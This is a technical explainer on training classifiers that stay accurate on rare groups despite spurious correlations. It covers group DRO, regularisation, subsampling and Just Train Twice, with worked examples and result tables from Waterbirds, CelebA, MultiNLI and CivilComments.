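The bound is not guaranteed to hold for neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. The algorithm could settle at a point where small changes don't help but very different parameters would give a lower worst-group loss. The bound also applies to the average of the parameters over training, but developers normally keep the parameters from a single point. When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set, the guarantee covers the worst-group loss on that set, not on new data.

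### Why fixed weights are not enough

A simpler approach is to fix the weights before training, usually by inverse-frequency upweighting, which gives every group the same total weight. On Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land. The algorithm above would be equivalent if its group weights stayed equal throughout training.

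Sagawa and colleagues use a standard duality argument to prove that, when the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights leads to the group DRO solution. If the allowed parameters and mixtures also form closed, bounded and convex sets, the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter, so there is a saddle point (θ*, q*). At this point, q* is the worst mixture for θ*, and θ* minimises the loss weighted by q*.

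The group weights for which minimising the weighted average loss also minimises the worst-group loss need not be equal, and they depend on more than group size. Suppose two groups have losses θ² and 4(1 − θ)². The larger loss is smallest at θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44. Minimising the weighted average gives this θ when the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Equal weights give θ = 0.8, where the losses are 0.64 and 0.16. Finding the right weights in advance is as hard as solving the original problem, because they depend on its solution.

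When the loss isn't convex, suitable weights may not exist at all. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points and one parameter. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Three candidate models are enough to see how this can happen:

- model A has a loss of 0 on the first point and 1 on the second;
- model B has a loss of 1 on the first point and 0 on the second;
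- model C has a loss of 0.6 on both.

Model C has the lowest worst-case loss, but no weighting of the two points selects it. Its weighted average loss is always 0.6. If the first point has weight w, model A's average is 1 − w and model B's is w, and one of these is always 0.5 or less. If model C had a loss of 0.4 on both points, equal weights would select it.

This example does not show how often the difference matters in practice. Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods with ResNet-50 and BERT in 2019, tuning regularisation strength and training time for each method. The figures are worst-group test accuracies, with standard deviations that reflect the number of test examples.

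| Dataset | ERM | Inverse-frequency upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

Upweighting gives most of the improvement over ERM on the two image datasets. Group DRO scores a further 3.4 points higher on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, roughly 2.0 and 1.5 times the combined standard deviation, so sampling error could account for much of this gain. Group DRO also had one more setting to tune on these datasets, an adjustment that favours small groups. Idrissi and colleagues later argued that simple balancing is competitive.

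On MultiNLI, the gap of 12.9 points is about six standard deviations, and upweighting did slightly worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that upweighting overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. The earlier MultiNLI results fit this explanation, because upweighting gives the smallest group one sixth of the total weight, about 23 times its share of the data, even though ordinary BERT already classified most of that group correctly. Group DRO can lower the weight of a rare group that turns out to be easy.

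### Where the method came from

Group DRO combines ideas from several earlier papers. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, explained why robustness needs groups. Many earlier DRO methods let the test distribution reweight individual examples freely, within a limit on its overall distance from the training distribution. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error rate over these test distributions ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, at least until the worst-case rate reaches 100%.

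A simplified version shows why. Suppose the worst-case distribution can multiply the weight of any example by up to five. The error rate is highest when the misclassified examples get as much weight as possible, so 5% becomes 25% and 10% becomes 50%. The classifier with fewer errors therefore has the lower worst-case error rate, wherever its errors fall. A background-only rule that is right on 95% of training images would beat a core-feature rule that is right on 90%.

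Hu and colleagues therefore required all examples in a group to share one weight. They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, with groups defined by class or, on four of the datasets, by subcategory. They measured the error rate under the worst allowed change in group proportions, and their method had the lowest rate in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the Adult dataset, for example, its worst-case error was 19.1%, compared with 30.4% for both ERM and the method that reweights individual examples. Its ordinary error was higher than ERM's, at 18.7% compared with 15.3%.

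Unlike group DRO, their method limits how much the group proportions can change. When the change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst-case weight on each example in group g is proportional to exp(L_g/γ), where γ depends on the limit. The later online update has the same exponential form. But with their limit of 0.5, the share of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds could rise from 1.2% to only about 23%. Allowing for a test set made up entirely of that group would require a limit of 4.45.

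Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, also sought robustness to every mixture, but for federated learning, where a central model learns from data held on many clients, such as phones. The mixture of clients that will use the model may differ from the mixture that supplied the data, so their objective minimises the loss on the worst mixture of client distributions. When every mixture is allowed, this is the group DRO objective with clients as the groups.

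Even with unlimited data, training on pooled data can give the worst-off client a higher loss than necessary. In a small example, two clients supply equal amounts of data, and every input is identical. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training on the pooled data gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, so client 2's loss is 0.837. Minimising the worst client's loss lowers that probability to 0.5, so both clients have a loss of 0.693.

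If one group is inherently harder to predict, minimising the largest loss can harm the other groups for a small gain in that one. In the example, client 2's labels are coin flips, so no model can bring its loss below 0.693. Lowering client 2's loss by 0.144 raises client 1's from 0.288 to 0.693.

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* when they trained language models on mixtures of news and restaurant reviews. News sentences are less predictable than reviews, so minimising the largest loss made training concentrate almost entirely on news. They instead minimised the largest excess loss, which is a topic's loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss possible on that topic. They obtained this estimate from a simple model of word pairs.

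This correction changes the answer considerably for the two clients. The lowest possible loss is 0 for client 1 and 0.693 for client 2, and assigning label 1 a probability of 0.8 minimises the larger of the two excesses over these values.

| Objective | Probability of label 1 | Loss, client 1 | Loss, client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.837 |
| Largest loss | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
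| Largest excess loss | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

The standard group DRO objective has no such correction, so it is best suited to groups whose lowest achievable losses are similar, and a group with many wrong labels could dominate training.

Oren and colleagues also developed the direct forerunner of the online algorithm. At each step, their method ranks the topics by average past loss and assigns weight in order, starting with the highest-loss topic. A topic's weight cannot exceed its share of the data divided by a setting α. With α = 0.2, a topic that makes up 10% of the data gets at most half of the weight, and topics far down the ranking get none. A small change in the ranking can therefore move a large amount of weight. To stabilise training, Oren and colleagues gave every topic a minimum weight and used moving averages of the losses. Sagawa and colleagues still found the method unstable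 in some settings, and replaced the ranking with the gradual exponential update.

### Faster convergence and more flexible mixtures

Mohri and colleagues also showed that robustness to every mixture requires more data. The sampling term in their bound on test loss grows with the square root of the sum of q_g²/n_g, where q_g is the weight on group g and n_g is its number of training examples. When the weights match the training proportions, this sum is 1/n, as in ordinary learning theory. When all the weight is on one group, it is 1/n_g, so the guarantee is only as good as one for a dataset of that size. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so putting all the weight on it makes the term about nine times larger. They therefore add a penalty that discourages weights far from the training proportions.

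A penalty of this kind may also affect the speed of convergence. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) proposes a faster method for a general minimax problem that includes the agnostic federated objective. Linear convergence means the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round, which is eventually much faster than the 1/√T rate of the bound above. But such results usually assume that the objective curves in both sets of variables. The group DRO objective is linear in the weights, so the faster rate may not apply without a penalty that adds curvature.

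In 2021, Krueger and colleagues extended the set of mixtures to affine combinations of the groups, in which the weights still sum to 1 but some can be negative. This covers shifts beyond the range of the training groups, but it still assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same.

### Allowing shifts within groups

Group DRO's assumption that the distribution within each group stays the same between training and test is least safe for small groups. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land can't represent every species, pose and background that belongs in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to allow for changes within groups. Its ambiguity set, the set of test distributions that training prepares for, has two levels. The proportions of the groups can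 change freely, as in group DRO, and the distribution within each group can also shift by a limited distance.

They measure this distance in the network's features, the numbers z(x) that enter its final layer. Each example can move by up to a radius r_g in any direction while its label stays the same. The training objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \; \max_{\|u - z(x_i)\| \le r_g} \ell(\theta; u, y_i), \qquad r_g = \frac{r}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

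where u stands for the moved features of example i and r is a setting. Small groups get a larger radius, because their training examples are a less reliable guide to the group. On Waterbirds, the radius for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. With r = 0, the objective is the same as in group DRO.

The formula is an upper bound on the true worst case, since some feature values within the radius may not correspond to any real image. The algorithm adds one operation to group DRO. After drawing an example, it moves the features one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings them back to the edge of the radius if they have gone beyond it. It uses the loss at the moved point to update the group weight and the parameters. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the features. Jo and colleagues prove the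 same convergence bound as for group DRO, but only for convex losses and fixed features, so the bound does not cover training a whole network.

To test the method, they changed one minority group in each of three datasets so that its test images differed from its training images. The waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. The blond men in CelebA wore glasses in testing but not in training. In a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the test images of one minority group by 90 degrees. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

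| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Hierarchical, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The clearest gain is on shifted CelebA, where glasses lower group DRO's score by almost 30 points and the hierarchical method recovers about 12 of them. On the shifted digits, group DRO's results had a standard deviation of 8.2 points across runs, which is larger than the 5.9-point gap between the methods. On the original datasets, the two methods are nearly equal.

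Both methods score higher on the shifted Waterbirds than on the original because the original mislabels three landbird species (the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark) as waterbirds. Jo and colleagues corrected this in the shifted version. With the same correction and no shift, group DRO scored 94.1% and the hierarchical method 95.1%, so the change of species lowered their scores by 2.4 and 1.4 points. The correction alone raised the hierarchical method's score on the unshifted data by 4.3 points, which is more than the gap between many competing methods on Waterbirds.

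Jo and colleagues also tested a version without groups, which lets the whole training distribution move by a limited distance. Its worst-group accuracy on shifted Waterbirds and CelebA was much lower at every limit they tried, so flexibility within groups does not replace group weights.

Developers have to choose the radius from the training data because they don't know the future shift. Jo and colleagues arrange each group's examples along a line by the similarity of their features, then hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other. They choose the radius that gives the best minority-group accuracy on the held-out examples. For waterbirds, the two ends differed in beak length. The procedure works to the extent that the variation within a group's training data resembles the future shift.

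## Keeping rare groups from being memorised

Group DRO can fail if the network memorises its training examples. The network can learn each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land from details that no other image shares, and still have a high loss on new images of such birds.

### When every training loss vanishes

The loss of group g on new data is the sum of two terms:

$$L_g^{\text{test}}(\theta) = L_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

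Here L_g is the training loss and δ_g is the generalisation gap, the amount by which the loss on new data exceeds the training loss. An overparameterised model, one large enough to fit every training example, can make L_g nearly zero for every group. It then nearly minimises both the average loss used by ERM and the largest group loss used by group DRO. The remaining error is δ_g, which neither objective includes.

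The group DRO algorithm also stops correcting at this point. When a group's loss is zero, the algorithm multiplies the group's weight by exp(0) = 1, which leaves it unchanged. A well-fitted example also has almost no gradient, whatever its weight.

In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and BERT with the usual regularisation for each network. Training lasted 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, but on CelebA test images both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

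Two later papers looked for the memorised examples inside the network. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small share of neurons accounts for the network's correct predictions on minority training examples. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly affected the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) reports that removing the neurons most critical to individual minority examples raised worst-group accuracy on test data in about 75% of cases. Memorised details may therefore worsen predictions on new examples.

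### Strong penalties and early stopping

Regularisation can stop the model from fitting every example, and Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms. The first, an L2 penalty, adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, which favours small parameters. They raised λ from the ResNet default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second, early stopping, ends training before the model has fitted every example. They stopped after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table shows worst-group accuracy on training and test data.

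| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
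| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, regularisation more than doubled group DRO's worst-group accuracy, from 41.1% to 86.7% with a strong L2 penalty and 88.3% with early stopping. ERM never exceeded 41.1%. Under a strong penalty, no model can fit all the examples, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. ERM models got most of the rare group wrong even in training, because those examples hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO models kept their training accuracy on the rare group high, and most of that accuracy held on test images because the generalisation gap was smaller.

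Regularisation alone does not stop a model from relying on a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the penalty that raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 84.6% lowered ERM's from 60.0% to 21.3%.

With standard regularisation, group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds, so Sagawa and colleagues' summary that it does no better than ERM is true only of CelebA and, roughly, MultiNLI. Both methods fitted every Waterbirds training image, but models that fit the same data perfectly can still differ, and group DRO's higher weight on rare groups early in training may have led the network to rely more on the birds. The strong L2 penalty added another 7.7 points, so changing the objective accounts for more of the gain on this dataset than the penalty does.

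On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT with seven L2 penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. *STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every step much as an L2 penalty does, helped a newer language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with a variant of group DRO. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss of all nine groups. That experiment compares only two settings, and a model can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its mistakes without making fewer of them.

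The best penalty also depends on the learning rate. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer, so shrinking the weights changes the effective size of each training step more than it changes the predictions. Sagawa and colleagues had to choose a new learning rate for each penalty. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001.

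### Adjusting for group size

Even a strong penalty leaves a larger generalisation gap in small groups. In the Waterbirds model with strong L2, the difference between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Ideally, training would minimise the largest value of L_g + δ_g, but δ_g is unknown. Sagawa and colleagues replace it with a rough estimate that depends only on the group's size:

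$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group, and C is a setting that reflects how easily the model overfits. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, in which the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

With C = 2, the adjustments for Waterbirds are:

| Group | Training images | 2/√n |
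|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.27 |

If training makes the adjusted losses equal, the training loss on waterbirds on land will be 0.23 lower than on landbirds on land. This difference is meant to offset the larger gap between training loss and loss on new images for waterbirds on land. The added term does not depend on θ, so it affects the group weights but not the gradient of any group's loss. It therefore does not help a model that already fits every example, because increasing a group's weight has no effect when its gradient is zero.

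Combined with strong L2 regularisation, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group error by more than a third. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Accuracy was similar across groups with C = 2, but C = 4 overcorrected, leaving accuracy lower on the large groups than on the small ones.

On CelebA, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so with C = 2 the largest difference between two groups' adjustments would be 0.05, a fifth of the difference on Waterbirds. The penalty had also made the generalisation gaps on CelebA more even across groups.

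### Why larger models can do worse

Another way to stop a model from fitting every training example is to make it smaller. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes with inverse-frequency upweighting. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they extracted features with a fixed ResNet-18, randomly combined them to make between 1 and 10,000 new features, and fitted a logistic regression to these. They used the same random-feature method on the simulated data described earlier.

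| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, models that fit all training data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The best small models did not fit their training data. The smallest CelebA network, for example, misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training examples. Average test error, however, fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked a large model.

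Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to how many examples a model must memorise. In the simulation, a model that uses the shortcut fits the majority almost perfectly and must memorise only the 300 minority points. A model that uses the core features gets roughly 16% of the 3,000 points wrong, so it must memorise about 480. If training favours the solution with less memorisation, a large model will use the shortcut. A small model cannot memorise 300 points, and upweighting gives those points half of the total weight, so using the shortcut would result in a high training loss.

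Two further simulations support this account. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut features with noise, or when they made the majority and minority groups equal in size. With equal groups, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 50% of the points, while one that uses the core features must still memorise only 16%.

They also proved a version of the argument for logistic regression with one core feature, one shortcut feature and many noise features. When the model can separate the training data perfectly, training without a penalty leads to the separator with the smallest weights:

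$$\min_{w} \; \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every example } i$$

With enough noise features, each example has a nearly unique noise pattern. Putting weight on that pattern corrects the prediction for that example and hardly affects any other, but it adds to ‖w‖². This means ‖w‖² grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses only the core feature. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut model has the smaller ‖w‖².

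Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with enough noise features and can be below 1/4 with none. The proof requires that at most one example in 2,001 belongs to a minority group, compared with about one in 20 in Waterbirds. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it matters on real data comes from the experiments.

The same analysis shows that upweighting fails here because the constraints include every example once, whatever its weight. Suppose a classifier has a single input, with negative examples at −3 and −1 and a positive example at 1. The minimum-norm separator puts the boundary at 0, midway between the nearest examples of each class. Giving the example at −3 a hundred times more weight doesn't move this boundary, but deleting the example at −1 moves it to −1. A penalty strong enough to prevent a perfect fit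 makes the example weights matter again. With λ = 0.1, large upweighted models had much lower worst-group errors, although a small model was still best on CelebA.

The harm from size depends on how the model is trained. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that larger models trained by ERM generally did no worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This is compatible with the 2020 study, in which ERM models had high worst-group errors at every size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT and newer pretrained image networks (ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin), and found that larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided that the classes were suitably balanced. There is therefore little reason to choose a small pretrained model just to prevent memorisation.

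### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

If the boundary depends on which examples are present and not on their weights, removing examples should work where upweighting fails. Group subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains by ERM on the remaining examples. This leaves 224 images (4 × 56) on Waterbirds, or 4.7% of the training set, and 5,548 images on CelebA, or 3.4%.

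Despite this loss of data, subsampling reversed the effect of model size in the 2020 experiments. Larger models had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with upweighting on all the data. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%.

Idrissi and colleagues then compared balancing with more elaborate methods on four datasets, again using ResNet-50 and BERT. They tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset, with five runs of each, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. In the table, balanced sampling draws equally often from each group and keeps all the data. The figures are worst-group test accuracies, except in the column showing how much of the training data subsampling keeps.

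| Dataset | Share kept by subsampling | ERM | Balanced sampling | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 3.4% | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 18.9% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| Average | | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the highest average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, it averages 81.3%, the same as balanced sampling and slightly less than subsampling's 82.2%. MultiNLI is also the only dataset where Idrissi and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the methods that use group labels.

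They attribute this exception to the weakness of the shortcut. Few MultiNLI pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier needs many other features to do well, and subsampling throws away more than 95% of the examples it could learn them from. Group DRO can give more weight to a high-loss group while still using the rest of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues also tested how much each method depends on regularisation by selecting only among models with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. On Waterbirds, group DRO did best with much stronger regularisation than subsampling. Its best settings were a weight decay of 1 and about 6 of 360 epochs, compared with 0.01 and about 175 epochs for subsampling.

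Stopping balanced sampling early has an effect similar to subsampling. In one epoch on Waterbirds, balanced sampling draws about 1,200 images from each group, with repeats, so the model sees each waterbird on land about 21 times but only about 29% of the landbirds on land. With more epochs, the model sees the rest of the large group and has more chances to memorise the small one.

Subsampling is also faster, with a median time per epoch of 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. The per-epoch comparison overstates the speedup on Waterbirds, where the best subsampled model needed about 29 times as many epochs. On CelebA, the best subsampled model needed fewer epochs as well as less data.

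Balancing only the classes needs no group labels, but it can make memorisation worse. LaBonte and colleagues found that when classes were sampled or weighted equally, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. They believe the models overfitted the minority group within the rarer class, whose examples appear far more often under balanced sampling. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse.

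Discarding examples from the larger class has a different weakness, because it can also shrink a rare group within that class. On Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds by a factor of 3.3, which reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 and lowers worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it helps, because the blond men belong to the smaller class and all of them remain. LaBonte and colleagues suggest discarding only part of the larger class, then sampling the remaining data so that the classes are equally frequent. This gave better results than the other forms of class balancing on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

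### Which penalties reduce reliance on the shortcut

In the experiments above, an L2 penalty helped by stopping the model from fitting everything. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) analyses whether a penalty alone can reduce reliance on a shortcut. It considers linear models with three kinds of input: core features that the developer knows, core features that the developer doesn't know, and shortcuts. The L1 and L2 penalties apply only to the unknown core features and the shortcuts, because the developer can't tell these apart.

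Hong and colleagues argue that an L2 penalty always shrinks the weight on a shortcut, while an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, may not. Suppose a shortcut is an exact copy of an unknown core feature whose correct weight is 1. The L1 penalty is 1 however the model divides this weight between the two features, so the model may put it all on the shortcut. The L2 penalty is 1 if one feature has all the weight but 0.5 if they share it equally, so the model puts half on the shortcut.

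The claim about L2 does not hold in general. Take a core feature and a shortcut, each with variance 1 and with correlation ρ between them, and let the label be the core feature plus noise. With unlimited data, regression without a penalty gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the shortcut a weight of 0. An L2 penalty of strength λ on both changes the shortcut's weight to

$$\hat\beta_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}$$

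For ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.53 on the core feature and 0.25 on the shortcut. The penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over two correlated features than when it is concentrated on the core feature. At λ = 5, the weights fall to 0.15 and 0.11, so the stronger penalty reduces the shortcut's weight from its peak but also suppresses the core feature.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general result for linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features. Without a penalty, and with enough data, the model does not rely on the shortcut on average. The penalty that gives the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut still rises as the penalty grows. Choosing the penalty by average performance therefore selects a model that relies partly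 on the shortcut. They also show that an overparameterised model built on random features behaves like a linear regression with an added penalty, so removing the explicit penalty from a large model may not remove its reliance on the shortcut.

Hong and colleagues' experiments also contradict their general claim about L2. On simulated data, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known core features. When it was also correlated with unknown ones, both L1 and L2 increased the model's dependence on it. Both also failed when the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label. Only causal effect regularisation worked in all three cases. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label, but the experimenters set this effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which essentially told the method which feature was the shortcut.

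On real data, the results depended heavily on the strength of the penalty. For MultiNLI, strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation words but also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even in the simulated case where they had all worked for a linear model. These results give little support for using a penalty alone against an unidentified shortcut. With group labels, the objective or the balanced data provides the missing information about the shortcut, and regularisation keeps the model from simply memorising the rare groups.

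### Choosing between the options

The first check is each group's training accuracy. If the worst group has training accuracy near 100% but much lower test accuracy, the model has probably memorised its examples, and changing the group weights alone is unlikely to help much. If training accuracy is also low, as with ERM under a strong penalty, the group needs more weight, or its examples may be inherently hard.

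When group labels are available, subsampling is a sensible first attempt, as Idrissi and colleagues recommend. It adds no hyperparameters and depends little on regularisation. It keeps a share of the data equal to the number of groups times the size of the smallest group, divided by the size of the training set. A low share is less of a concern when the shortcut affects most of the data, as in Waterbirds, than when it affects only a few examples, as in MultiNLI.

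If subsampling discards too much data, group DRO with early stopping is the better-supported choice, since it improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets in the 2019 experiments. Developers should save models often, because the best one may come after a single epoch. For image networks, an L2 penalty is also worth trying if developers tune the learning rate along with it. For language models, the results with BERT and Llama conflict, so developers should test the penalty on their own task.

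The group adjustment is most useful when the smallest group still has a much larger generalisation gap than the others. Setting δ_g = C/√n_g equal to the measured gap gives a starting value of C = δ_g√n_g. For example, if a group has 56 training examples and its validation loss exceeds its training loss by 0.4, a reasonable first value is 0.4 × √56, or about 3.

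## Finding and upweighting hard examples when groups are unlabelled

Group DRO and group subsampling need a group label for every training example. These labels can be expensive, and developers may not know which attribute to label. Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead uses the training examples that a first model misclassifies. If that model relied on the shortcut, many of these examples should belong to the minority groups.

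### The two stages of Just Train Twice

The method works as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM for T epochs, stopping while it still misclassifies part of the training set.
2. Collect the misclassified training examples in an error set E.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on this set by ERM.

The second model therefore minimises

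$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \; + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

With λ = 1, the second run is ordinary training. The error set stays fixed throughout that run, unlike in CVaR DRO, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so only the training set lacks group labels.

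Training of the first model has to stop early because a large network eventually fits every training example, which leaves the error set empty and makes the second stage the same as ERM. Stopping too early also gives a poor error set. A model that has learned only that landbirds are more common, and so always predicts "landbird", would put all 1,113 waterbirds into the error set and none of the landbirds on water. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60. Even 60 epochs counts as early here because their low learning rate (0.00001) and strong L2 penalty slow the fitting of individual images.

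### What the error set contains

For Waterbirds, the appendix gives T = 60 and λ = 100. The error set includes 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land (87.5% recall). These 49 images make up 19.1% of the set (its precision), so the set has about 257 images.

Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. Landbirds on water are 3.8% of the training data and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they make up about 26% of the error set, or 68 images. The table shows the same calculation for the other groups and how repeating the error set 100 times changes each group's share of the training weight.

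| Group | Training images | Images in error set | Weight in ERM | Weight in JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 73.0% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 68 | 3.8% | 22.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1.2% | 16.2% |
| Total | 4,795 | about 257 | 100% | 100% |

The error set grows from 5.4% of the training weight to 85%. The 49 waterbirds on land account for 16.2%, up from 1.0%.

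More than half of the error set comes from waterbirds on water, which are a majority group. The error set is therefore a mediocre detector of minority examples. It contains about 117 of the 240, and 140 of its 257 images are from majority groups. But the new weights still remove most of the shortcut's value. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and 1.6% of those on land are waterbirds. In the reweighted data, the figures are 68% and 56%. "Waterbird" is now the more likely label on either background, so a model that sees only the background can do no better than always predicting "waterbird".

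### Results on four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with group DRO and with the earlier method Learning from Failure, again using ResNet-50 and BERT. The last column of the table shows how much JTT closed the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | Learning from Failure | JTT | Group DRO | Gap closed by JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
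| CelebA | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

The paper reports that JTT closes 75% of the gap on average, which is the mean of the four percentages. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 78%, because this gives more weight to CelebA, which has the largest gap. The individual percentages range from 48% to 95%, which neither average shows.

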